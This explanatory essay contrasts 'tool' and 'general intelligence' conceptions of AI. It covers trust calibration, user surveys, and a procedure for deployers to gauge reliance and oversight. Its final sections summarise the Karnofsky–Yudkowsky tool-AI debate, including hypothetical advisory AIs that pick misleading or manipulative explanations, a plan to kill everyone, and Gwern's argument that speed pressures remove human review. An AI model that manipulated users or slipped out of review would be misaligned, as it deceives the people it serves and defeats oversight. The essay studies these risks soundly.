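# AI as a tool or as a general intelligence: how each conception affects reliance and oversight

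## The two conceptions, and what reliance and oversight mean

Two conceptions of artificial intelligence (AI) systems recur. On the tool conception, an AI system is an instrument for certain tasks and serves goals that its user sets. On the general-intelligence conception, it has a broad ability that extends to tasks nobody has tried it on. The difference matters more in practice with large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text to continue it, and which underlie current chatbots. A chatbot will answer questions about contract law, a skin rash or a spreadsheet in the same fluent prose, so its users need some belief about where its ability ends. That belief can affect how much of the output they accept unchecked and how closely an organisation supervises the system.

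To illustrate the contrast with a US tax question, The Finance Buff, a personal-finance website, gave four chatbots a test case about a household with Social Security benefits and told them to use only official 2026 figures from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The site's own calculator gave a federal income tax of about $1,640, while ChatGPT 5.4 Thinking Mini gave $325.

Suppose two people receive that answer. One uses the chatbot as a text tool. She wanted a plain explanation of how the government taxes benefits, and she works out any numbers elsewhere. She enters her income and deductions in a calculator or an IRS worksheet and finds that the result differs from the chatbot's figure by more than $1,300. The other regards the chatbot as an expert on everything. He checks that he typed his income correctly and understood the reply, then sets aside $325 without checking the chatbot's figure.

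One test case on free versions of the chatbots cannot show how often such errors occur, but other tests suggest warning signs the second user could have looked for. In NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three testers put the same seven questions to three chatbots. The chatbots got a lot right, especially where the answer was black and white, but they also gave different answers to the same question on different tries and made assumptions about who was asking. The second user might therefore have noticed a problem if he had asked twice, or asked what the chatbot had assumed about his household. Rereading a fluent reply would not have warned him. If the first user refuses even the black-and-white answers, she loses correct help. Erin Collins, the US National Taxpayer Advocate, took a middle position, advising taxpayers not to rely solely on AI answers, according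 to Thomson Reuters.

The software in a military drone and the chatbot on a phone are different systems that are both called AI, so success with one is poor evidence about the other. The second user's reasoning is still understandable, because news articles can group such systems together. The Star's *A word to the wise* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times test of four chatbots on eight fictional tax situations, opens by saying that AI operates military drones, replaces programmers and changes cancer treatment, and then tells readers not to file their taxes with it. Even a chatbot that explains a rule well may apply it badly. Futurism's *Tax-Bot Cometh*, on the same test, quotes a commentator who said that the models improve dramatically every six months and still give "roughly the right answer". That may be enough for an explanation, but a tax return needs the exact figure.

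### Three questions inside one contrast

Each conception combines answers to three separate questions, so the two are not ends of a single scale. The questions are how broad the system's ability is, how independently it acts, and whether it has a mind.

Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks a system can do or learn to do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it from 0 to 5 in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. At level 1 a system masters one task, such as a single game, and at level 5 it can do every cognitive task that humans can. There is a separate dispute over how to define and test the upper end of that scale.

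Independence, or autonomy, is the extent to which a system runs without its user's involvement. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and act on other systems. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its ability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while an agent that can only call a calculator has a great deal if it runs all day with nobody watching.

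The question of mind is whether a system can reason, plan, feel or be conscious. Mental state attribution is a person's belief that a system has such capacities, whether or not it does.

Definitions of a "tool" differ in which of these questions they cover. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) places generative AI at the tool level when it works within tightly specified instructions on bounded subtasks, a definition that combines a limited job with human control. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a scale by Morris and colleagues on which "AI as a tool" means the human fully controls the task and automates only mundane parts of it. By that definition, a chatbot with very broad ability is still a tool as long as its user keeps control.

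Breadth and independence, taken together, give four kinds of system:

| | Answers a person, who then acts | Acts on other systems or on the world |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A tax calculator | A Waymo self-driving car |
| **General** | ChatGPT-3.5, the original chatbot without access to other software | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with control of a web browser |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score three of these systems for autonomy and generality, each from 0 to 5, and their scores show that a more autonomous system is not always more general. The Waymo car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality, ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 and 3, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets 3 and 3. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, matches Claude's 3 for autonomy but gets 1 for generality, the lowest of the four. The scores are the two authors' judgments, not test results. The language models are old, but later models occupy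 the same cells.

There is a case for treating generality and autonomy together. As *Defining AI Agents* describes their scale, Morris and colleagues expect higher levels of autonomy to become possible as systems grow more general. This is plausible and compatible with what Feng and colleagues argue, because greater ability makes more independence feasible but a developer can still withhold it.

The tax case shows why it is useful to separate breadth, consciousness and independence. The man who set aside $325 misjudged the breadth of the chatbot's abilities, and learning whether it was conscious would not have corrected him. If the chatbot could also have filed the return, its independence would have given his mistake worse consequences without making the arithmetic less accurate.

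### Dennett's three stances

The question of mind is the hardest of the three to settle. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett instead asked how best to predict what a system will do, a question people can answer in practice. Using the example of a chess-playing computer, he described three ways, or stances, in which a person might predict its moves.

Someone taking the physical stance predicts what a machine will do from the state of its parts and the laws of nature. They could in principle work out a computer's next move by tracing the electricity through its circuits, but in practice people keep this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the computer isn't plugged in.

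Someone taking the design stance ignores what a system is made of and predicts its behavior from what its makers built it to do, assuming that each part works as intended. This is how a typist knows that a bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin. A person who knew the chess program could follow its instructions to work out its reply to any move.

Taking the intentional stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires. A person playing chess against a computer supposes that it has information about the position and the goal of checkmate, works out the most rational move for it, and expects that move. Dennett thought this was the best hope against the strongest programs of 1971, which were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. The method also assumes that the program is well designed, and it fails wherever the program has a weakness.

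Dennett did not claim that the chess computer really had beliefs. He held that the choice of stance is practical and that one person can switch between stances, taking the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner, and the physical stance as its repairman. Taking the intentional stance toward a machine also does not imply that it has general intelligence. The stance worked on a computer that could only play chess, and Dennett called its rationality "pinched and artificial" because of that limit.

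A user who takes the intentional stance on the tax question might predict that the chatbot will give the correct sum because it knows the tax code and aims to answer correctly. This prediction assumes that the chatbot is well designed, and the figure of $325 shows the weakness of that assumption. A user who takes the design stance instead asks what the developers built the chatbot to do and on which tasks it has done that well.

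Later experimenters turned the stances into descriptions of AI. For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes long. One followed the physical stance, presenting language models as machines and explaining how they generate text. Another followed the design stance, presenting them as tools and covering the tasks they suit. The third drew on the intentional stance, presenting them as companions with intentions of their own. The videos match the two conceptions only loosely. The machine and tool videos both fit the tool conception, but the companion video concerns mind and company more than breadth of ability. Results from such videos therefore bear more directly on whether people attribute mental states to AI than on whether they believe a system can do any task.

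### Trust, reliance and oversight

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated equipment, Lee and See (2004) describe how beliefs about a system affect what people do with its output. Beliefs shape a person's attitude towards the system, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude, a willingness to depend on the system when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or letting it act. An operator may trust an automatic controller and still not rely on it because there isn't enough time to switch it on.

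People's stated trust in AI can be higher or lower than their reliance on it. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, describe research in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint whose participants reported less trust in AI than in human advisers on moral questions, but changed their judgments about equally in response to both. Answers to a trust questionnaire are therefore weak evidence of reliance. The review also notes that some philosophers think people can only rely on an AI system, as they rely on a chair, because trust presupposes good will or a sense of obligation in the one trusted. This objection may be sound, but the questionnaires are still usable because they record a willingness to depend on AI, which people plainly have.

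Appropriate reliance on an AI system means following it when it is right and not following it when it is wrong. Over-reliance means following it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that a user can score well without relying appropriately. If a system gives 90 correct answers in 100 and its user accepts all 100, the user gets 90 right but has over-relied ten times and shown no ability to tell good advice from bad. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure that ability.

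The concern predates chatbots. In a review of how people work with automation, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for relying on it too much and "disuse" for neglecting it, often because of false alarms. They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects human performance. Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

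Lee and See's answer is that trust should match what the system can do, and they specify the match in three respects:

- Calibration is the overall fit between trust and capability. Trust that exceeds capability leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of it leads to disuse.
- Resolution is how finely trust follows differences in capability. It is poor when a large change in what the system can do produces only a small change in trust.
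- Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function, or to a particular moment, instead of to the system as a whole.

Calibration may be most of the problem for a ship's navigation system, but specificity is harder to achieve for a chatbot that takes any question. The man with the tax question may have trusted the chatbot about the right amount on average across all his uses, but trusted its figure for his tax far too much.

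People who tend to trust automation do not necessarily oversee it poorly. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability stayed constant, while the others detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but say this explanation needs further investigation.

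Three more terms describe common mismatches. Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes the clearest cases, in which users defer to the output even though contradictory evidence is available.

Algorithm aversion is a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is at least as good as the alternative. Seeing the algorithm make a mistake can cause it. Everett and colleagues report that trust drops quickly after errors, especially on tasks people consider easy.

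Algorithm appreciation is the opposite tendency, in which people give advice more weight because it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. It is an error only when the advice does not deserve the extra weight.

Oversight is all the human checking, approving, interrupting and correcting of an AI system's work. Review is the part of oversight in which a person checks a finished output before anyone uses it, as the woman did with her calculator. Trust and oversight can partly substitute for each other. Lee and See observe that people rely on trust in place of supervision when nobody can watch directly, so misplaced trust does the most harm in systems that work out of sight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accordingly want oversight to increase with a system's independence. They recommend periodic review for a system that automates a single task, and continuous monitoring with a means of override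 for one that acts alone in most circumstances.

### Where the contrast comes from

For most of the history of AI, the tool conception fitted the products. Programmers wrote software for one task, and Dennett could describe the chess computer of 1971 as just "a machine for playing chess". But researchers had hoped for something broader since the field began. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver, which was meant to solve many kinds of problem with one method, though in practice it handled little beyond formal puzzles. By 2004 Lee and See were writing about automation that was no longer a "simple tool" with easily understood behaviour, and that people responded to socially. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, and companies began to sell a single chatbot for drafting, programming, study, medical questions and tax.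 Customers now had a product that would attempt many kinds of task, with no label showing which ones it did reliably.

Whoever deploys such a product has to supply that information. It makes sense to start with what users already believe, because a warning against over-reliance doesn't help people who ignore the system. The deployer can then judge whether the system is a tool or an agent and how general its intelligence is. After that, they can decide how far to rely on it for each task, and then how to describe it to users and how it should present itself in conversation. Review and supervision come last, because the checking a system needs depends on what people use it for and how much it can do before anyone looks.

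## Finding out how users conceive of the system

Few users have a worked-out theory of what a chatbot is. If a deployer asks them whether it is a tool or a general intelligence, they may pick the answer that sounds more sensible and go on using it as before. Researchers have instead asked people to describe the system with a metaphor, had them rate its mental capacities, asked narrower questions about trust and human-likeness, or looked at what people do with it.

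### Asking for a metaphor

An open question lets people describe AI in their own terms. The largest collection of such answers is in *From tools to thieves*, for which Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" and had them complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...". They recruited 12,933 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, at about 1,000 a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. They discarded 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's own replies to the question, and 11,790 metaphors remained after all exclusions.

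To sort the answers, they used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that similar metaphors had similar numbers. A clustering program put about 80% of them into 50 groups. The researchers merged these by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors", then added any leftover answer that was close enough to one of the 20. About a tenth of the answers fitted none. This table gives nine of the 20:

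| Metaphor | Share of answers | Change over the period | Link with trust, other things equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10% | Unclear | None (0.01) |
| Brain | 10% | No significant change | Higher (0.15) |
| Search engine | 9% | Fell | Lower (−0.10) |
| Assistant | 8% | Rose | None (0.00) |
| Computer | 7% | Fell | None (0.00) |
| Teacher | 3% | Rose | None (−0.04) |
| Friend | 2% | Rose | None (0.03) |
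| God | 1% | Rose | Higher (0.16) |
| Thief | 0.5% | No significant change | Lower (−0.60) |

The "tool" group includes calculators, engines, hammers and Swiss Army knives. Together with "search engine", "computer" and "library", it makes up about 32% of the answers, while "assistant", "child", "teacher" and "friend" make up about 17%. People more often compared AI to an instrument or a store of information than to a person, but neither set corresponds exactly to one of the two conceptions, since an assistant, for example, may do one job or any job. The reason a person gives is often more informative than the noun. In the "teacher" group, one participant wrote that AI always has the right answer, and another compared it to a relative who wrongly believes they know everything.

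The paper's description of its sample as nationally representative does not fit well with its own demographic figures. People aged 65 or over made up at most 2.7% of participants in any month, although they make up about a fifth of US adults. About two thirds of participants had at least a bachelor's degree. The shares are better read as describing younger, well-educated people who spend time online.

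Cheng and colleagues also scored each metaphor automatically for human-likeness, warmth and competence. For human-likeness, a language model estimated whether "he" or "she" was more likely than "it" in place of "AI". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "He is a teacher" is much more likely than "It is a teacher". For warmth and competence, they compared the meaning of each metaphor with lists of words that people associate with those qualities.

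Over the period, the share of human-like metaphors grew by 34%, staying within roughly 20% to 30% of answers. Warmth rose by 41% and competence fell by 8%. However, different people answered each month, and the share of white participants fell from 73.8% in the first month to 62.8% in the last. Non-white participants gave more human-like metaphors, so the changing sample may explain part of the rise. The trend for "tool", the metaphor that matters most here, is unusable because the paper reports a correlation of 0.91 with time but marks it as not significant, which cannot both be right with 12 monthly points.

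Participants then used a five-point scale to answer questions about trust, such as whether AI would produce accurate output. They used a seven-point scale to rate their willingness to adopt AI, for example by depending on its decisions. Age, gender, ethnicity, month and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. For willingness to adopt, the figures were 10%, 13% and 18%.

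The last column of the table comes from the full model. People who called AI a thief scored 0.60 points lower on the trust scale and were less willing to adopt it. Those who called it a brain or a god trusted it more and were more willing to adopt it. "Tool" predicted trust and adoption when the model included only the metaphors, but its coefficients dropped to about zero once warmth and competence were added. Frequent use, warmth and competence were by far the strongest predictors of trust, with coefficients of 1.54, 1.26 and 1.23. A deployer therefore learns little from hearing a user call AI a tool, and more from hearing how capable the user thinks it is. However, Cheng and colleagues measured only attitudes and intentions, and did not observe anyone relying on AI.

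### Rating the system's mental capacities

Ratings are easier to compare because everyone answers about the same capacities. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) combined ratings with a test of behaviour. In July and August 2024, 410 US adults rated ChatGPT from 1 to 100 on consciousness and on 20 other mental states. Ten concerned intelligence, such as reasoning, planning and memory, and ten concerned experience, such as fear, guilt and happiness. The average rating was 59 for intelligence, 12 for experience and 22 for consciousness. On consciousness, 43% of participants gave the lowest possible rating.

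The same people answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw "ChatGPT's choice" and could change their own. This advice came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control how accurate it was. Half the participants took the quiz before the ratings and half after.

People who thought ChatGPT more intelligent took more of its advice. The coefficient was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46), so a rating ten points higher was associated with about three more reversals per 100 disagreements. People who attributed more experience to ChatGPT took less of its advice, with a coefficient of −1.04 (−2.04 to −0.04). Colombatto and colleagues call this relationship weakly negative, despite the size of the coefficient. The model also includes an interaction between the two ratings, so unless the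 researchers centred the ratings first, −1.04 applies only to someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero.

People who attributed more consciousness to the chatbot were not more inclined to take its advice. The correlation was −0.10, too weak to establish a negative link, but the data were roughly 50 times more likely if there was no correlation than if there was a positive one. On this evidence, a deployer who worries that users will follow a chatbot's factual advice because they think it is conscious should instead ask them how intelligent they think it is. The researchers suggest that the result might differ for advice about a relationship or a bereavement, where the chatbot's perceived capacity for emotion may matter more.

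Participants who rated ChatGPT as more conscious said they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they took no more of its advice. Stated trust in ChatGPT's advice on the quiz did correlate with taking that advice (0.58), but people answered that question after the quiz, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

#### Why taking the advice did not help

Participants reversed 58.3% of the answers on which ChatGPT appeared to disagree with them. Their accuracy rose only from 62.7% to 63.1%, because the advice was 62.5% accurate, almost the same as their first answers.

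Each question had two options, so whenever the participant and adviser disagreed, one of them was right. They disagreed on 38.6% of questions, or about 15 of the 40. Because they were equally accurate overall, each must have been right in about half of those disagreements. A typical participant reversed about nine answers, and these changes corrected an error about as often as they introduced one.

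Participants would have done far better, reaching about 82% accuracy, if they had reversed only the seven or eight answers on which the advice was right. But they had little to help them learn to tell good advice from bad, since the only feedback the paper describes was on attention checks. People who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to take it. The reversal rate therefore measures how much participants relied on the advice, but not whether that reliance was appropriate.

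The design is also correlational. The researchers did not change anyone's beliefs about ChatGPT's intelligence, so they cannot show that those beliefs caused people to take its advice. A third factor, such as a general liking for technology, could make people both see ChatGPT as more intelligent and take more of its advice. Experiments that give people different messages about a system come closer to a causal test. Chen and colleagues changed what mental capacities people attributed to language models by presenting the models as companions.

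People can call a chatbot an assistant or a teacher while thinking that it feels nothing, so consciousness ratings can also help researchers avoid misreading the metaphors users choose. The average rating fell from 25.6 in a July 2023 survey to 21.5 in the summer of 2024, while Cheng and colleagues' participants were choosing more human-like comparisons. Colombatto and colleagues suspect that differences between the two samples explain the fall.

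### Asking direct questions

Asking users directly takes little effort and can isolate a single topic. Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025. Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 44.9% said the interactions felt slightly human-like, 36.2% said moderately, 5.3% said completely, and 12.1% said not at all.

Those figures are hard to interpret, because a person might call a chatbot human-like for its chatty style, its apparent understanding or its supposed feelings. People may also misreport their own views. Cheng and colleagues asked for metaphors partly because earlier research had found that people treat computers as social actors without realising that they see them as human-like.

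The questions about trust are more useful to a deployer. Between 63% and 71% of respondents trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information on elections, health, legal matters, climate change and public services, but only 38% did so for advice on personal relationships. So people do distinguish between some tasks. Judging whether their trust is well placed would also require data on how accurate the chatbots are on each topic.

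Regular use was by far the strongest predictor of trust. Regular users' odds of trusting chatbots were 3.3 to 4.5 times those of other respondents. This may be because use builds trust or because people who trust chatbots use them more. Either way, a deployer who surveys only active users will overstate how much the whole intended audience trusts the system. The UK survey has a milder form of this problem. Enock and Margetts also recruited through Prolific, and 92.7% of their respondents had used a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos survey for the BBC.

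### Inferring beliefs from use

Records of use do not depend on what people are willing or able to say. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) persuaded 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donate them. The histories contain about 825,000 turns, each a user's message and the reply. When they wrote most of their messages, participants had not heard of the research and so had no reason to perform for it.

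The researchers used GPT-4o to label the role the user gave ChatGPT in each turn. It was an adviser with superior knowledge in 47.6% of turns, an assistant carrying out instructions in 38.1%, and a companion of equal standing in 14.2%. The most common topics were health and finance for the adviser, email drafting and languages for the assistant, and role-play and mental health for the companion. More than 80% of participants used ChatGPT as an adviser every month, and more than 80% used it as an assistant, so most must have done both. Users may therefore not hold a single conception of ChatGPT, since the same person can tell it how to write an email and defer to its advice about a rash.

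In apps built for companionship, the kind of conversation also varies with the AI's role. *Frictionless Love* (2026) sorted 8,207 interactions by the metaphorical role of the AI companion. People sought knowledge in 49% of interactions with a "philosopher", 40% with a "coach" and 30% with a "therapist". Since people use companions for knowledge as well as company, deployers still need to ask how far users believe what a companion tells them.

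Karnam and colleagues' participants used ChatGPT for more things over time. Their measure of topic diversity rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025, which is equivalent to going from about three equally common topics to between five and six, if they used natural logarithms. The share of participants who treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once a month rose from around 40% to nearly 70%, though companionship still made up only 9.1% of the average participant's turns. Karnam and colleagues regard a user who brings ChatGPT programming, health, cooking and personal problems as treating it as a general-purpose partner. This is the closest thing in the records to users conceiving of it as a general intelligence. But a person who asks ChatGPT about everything may also check every answer, and the records wouldn't show this because the checking happens outside the chat.

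The labels need careful interpretation. GPT-4o identified the role correctly in 72% of a sample of 262 turns that the researchers checked by hand. They also reported that users seemed to treat ChatGPT as human-like in 22.5% of messages, but they counted 71.7% of those messages because the user addressed it as "you", and 17.5% because the user included words such as "please". English offers few other ways to address a chatbot than "you", so such figures are weak evidence that anyone believes it has a mind.

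Public posts are another kind of record, and they include people's reasons. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes an analysis of more than 230,000 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2025. About 31% expressed trust in generative AI, 26% distrust and 41% neither. The most common reason for both trust and distrust was personal experience, and people wrote more about whether the systems worked than about whether they were ethical. However, people who post in AI forums are an unusual group, and they may post mainly when something has gone very well or badly.

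#### Why people keep using a system they distrust

Interviews can provide explanations that are missing from the records. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*. From April to June 2025 the participants kept video diaries, and researchers interviewed them at home or at work for about two hours.

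Participants most often reported that AI made them more able to shape their own lives, and this feeling seemed to outweigh the system's mistakes. One business owner asked a chatbot for an investor presentation. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using the chatbot because she felt it had helped her with larger things, including leaving a religious cult. A medical student who received a false figure in investment advice was no more cautious afterwards, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

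The student would presumably score low on a trust questionnaire, and a deployer might wrongly conclude that he was in no danger of over-relying on the system. His continued use wouldn't show over-reliance either, since he could keep asking questions and check every answer. The deployer has to find out what he does with an answer before he acts on it.

People who described the system in broader terms also used it in more parts of their lives. A teacher in Singapore with a settled life and many friends regarded AI strictly as a tool and used it for administration, lesson planning and proofreading. An American with several jobs and little support called her chatbot her trainer, nutritionist, adviser and "big sister", and consulted it about grief, diet and a boyfriend. Beacock and colleagues suggest that people with less stable lives use AI more broadly and feel they gain more from it. If so,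 the users with the broadest conception of AI may also have the fewest people to catch a mistake. The sample was small, the researchers selected heavy users, and interviews cannot establish causes. Google funded the work and employs several of its authors.

### A procedure for a deployer

A deployer can learn what its users believe about its product from a short interview or questionnaire, but not from published surveys. The answers are more informative when the deployer compares them with what people do. The steps below run from the least leading question to the most specific, because a question about trust or feelings can suggest an answer to the open question if it comes first.

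| Step | Sample question or task | Sign of a misleading answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get a description | "This system is like ... because ..." | The user repeats the product's advertising, pastes in a chatbot's reply or gives no reason |
| 2. Test for breadth | "Which of these eight jobs would you give it? Which results would you check?" Include jobs nobody has tested it on and one it cannot do. | The user calls it "just a tool" but would hand over all eight jobs unchecked |
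| 3. Rate capacities | "From 0 to 100, how well can it reason? Plan? Remember what you told it? Feel?" | Every rating is the same, or the user means "it sounds as if it can" |
| 4. Ask about a real case | "When did you last use one of its answers? What did you do before you acted on it?" | The user describes what people ought to do and cannot recall a case |
| 5. Ask about an error | "When was it last wrong? What did you change afterwards?" | The user reports low trust but changed nothing, or has never looked for an error |
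| 6. Watch some work | Give the user a few typical tasks in which some of the system's answers are wrong. | The user checks more than usual because someone is watching |

The second step best distinguishes the two conceptions. A user who sees the system as a tool will give it some jobs, withhold others and have reasons for the difference, while a user who sees it as a general intelligence will tend to trust it with untested jobs because it has handled familiar ones. When the answers conflict, the real case and the observed work deserve more weight than the description or the ratings.

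It helps to let one answer count in several categories when sorting users' descriptions, because a single category can leave out part of what someone said. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) classified people's accounts of their chatbot use under productivity, entertainment, relationships and curiosity, and counted someone who talked to the chatbot like a friend and for fun under both relationships and entertainment.

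A dozen interviews can reveal beliefs the deployer had not thought of, but they cannot show how common each belief is. Even with 100 randomly chosen users, a belief held by 10% of the sample could be held by anywhere from about 4% to 16% of all users. The deployer should include people who tried the system and gave up, since they are the most likely to under-rely on it. It should also ask users again after a major change to the product.

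## Judging whether the system is a tool or an agent

A deployer that knows what its users believe about a system still has to work out whether they are right. The product's name doesn't help much, because companies use "assistant" and "agent" for very different things. It is more useful to check for three features of a tool. The user chooses the goal, the system does a limited job and then stops, and the user can inspect the result before it takes effect.

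| | Spell-checker | Chatbot answering one question | System left to work for hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The goal is the user's** | Yes | Mostly: the user chooses the question, but the developer's training shaped what counts as a good answer | Partly: the user sets the overall goal and the system sets the steps towards it |
| **The action is bounded** | Yes: it underlines a word and lists alternatives | Yes: it writes one reply and stops | Only by its permissions and any limits on time or spending |
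| **The user can inspect the result first** | Yes, and can judge it at a glance | Yes, but may not be able to judge it | Only if someone has arranged for this |

Even the spell-checker loses one of these features, the chance to inspect a change before it takes effect, if its maker turns it into autocorrect. Autocorrect uses the same dictionary but replaces the word as the person types, so the message may go out before they notice.

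The chatbot has a different weakness, which is that users can inspect an answer before acting on it but may not notice that it is wrong. This happened to the man who set aside $325 for his tax.

The arrangements around a system matter most when it is left to work for hours. Suppose a company asks such a system to fix a fault in its billing software. The system reads the files, changes some code, runs tests and tries again, so it is an agent. If it works on a copy and an engineer must approve the changes, the company keeps much of the protection of a tool. If the system can also email customers about the fault, each email takes effect as soon as it is sent. The deployer should therefore apply the three criteria to each thing the system is permitted to do, rather than once to the whole product.

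### The proposal for AI that only advises

The argument over tools and agents was at first about systems that did not yet exist. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a research group that hoped to make very capable AI safe by giving it the right goals. He argued, in a text reposted as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, that the institute had neglected a safer design, an AI that has no goals and only gives advice.

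His model was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores them on distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. From this example he argued as follows:

1. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have.
2. An agent then carries out that action. A tool reports it, with its likely consequences and the other high-scoring options.
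3. Where programmers can separate the calculation from the execution, they can replace the execution with a report. Most existing software allows this. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could simply list its candidate answers and their scores.
4. Nothing in the tool version instructs the program to bring about a high score in the world. It may misinterpret a question and rank a poor option first, but it has no reason to trick anyone.
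5. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), a contested term for a system with roughly the breadth of human ability, could therefore run as a tool. It would be extremely useful and far safer than an AGI running as an agent.

Karnofsky's tool has no goals of its own. This distinguishes it from an "oracle", an AI that has goals but that humans confine to answering questions, and that might try to influence the people who question it. In reply to people who thought a tool would need to act in order to gather data, he said it could treat its existing data as fixed and recommend what else to collect, and a person would decide whether to collect it. He found it intuitive that intelligence involves scoring options before acting on any of them, but said he was not highly confident of this.

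Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, challenged the calculation in the first step in his *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He pointed out that even Google Maps does not check every route, and that faster search methods may return a route that is only close to the best. A search can be hard even when scoring the results is easy. Anyone can count the moves in a given Rubik's Cube solution, but mathematicians and programmers needed about 30 years to produce a program that solves any position in 20 moves or fewer. On an open-ended problem, the option the system shows depends on the search method as well as the user's request. The designer of a tool, like the designer of an agent, therefore has to build and understand a powerful search.

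The result is also hard to explain. A chess computer such as IBM's Deep Blue can recommend a move, but its full reason for the move is a tree of billions of move sequences. An AI might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, but people could not verify that the protein would fold as predicted.

A designer might respond by requiring plans that users can understand. But then the system has to select explanations by their effect on the user, and Yudkowsky thought every obvious way of scoring that effect could go wrong. In his example, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. A system scored only on accurate predictions could tell the patient that death is certain. The patient then gives up and dies, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. A system scored on good outcomes could tell the patient something false that leads to a good outcome,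 and one scored on happiness could persuade the patient to take drugs.

Yudkowsky did not claim that any of these failures was certain. They undermine Karnofsky's fourth step, because a system that selects explanations by their effect on the reader may select misleading ones. But they don't show that advice is as dangerous as action, since the user can still refuse. *Tools versus agents*, part of the same debate, describes an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. Anyone who read the list would reject the first plan, while an agent might have carried it out. Inspection can stop an obviously terrible plan, but it is much less likely to catch a faulty DNA sequence. Yudkowsky admitted that he had not worked out precisely what people gain when a human approves an AI's suggestion.

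Designers may be able to get round part of his objection. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that a designer can have a system score each plan by what would happen if the client carried it out, without scoring how likely the client is to accept it. The system then gains nothing by manipulating the client. However, Drexler expected that competition might still favour systems whose messages were appealing for the wrong reasons.

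### Whether tools turn into agents

Karnofsky thought software's natural role was to advise people. Yudkowsky replied that most software acts without waiting for a human decision. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up window, and a car adjusts its fuel mixture without the driver's approval. People notice the programs that do wait for them, but programmers generally require a human decision only where it is worth the delay.

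The writer Gwern turned this into a general argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Part of the argument is about speed and uses Amdahl's law, which gives the limit on how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If a human reviewer takes a share *h* of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast, so a reviewer who takes half the time limits the gain to twofold. The reviewer's share grows as the AI gets faster. If a job takes nine hours of computing and one hour of checking, the checking is a tenth of the total. Once the computing takes one hour, the checking is half, and the company has a much stronger reason to drop it.

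Reviewers can also make results worse. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which a human and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the humans mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

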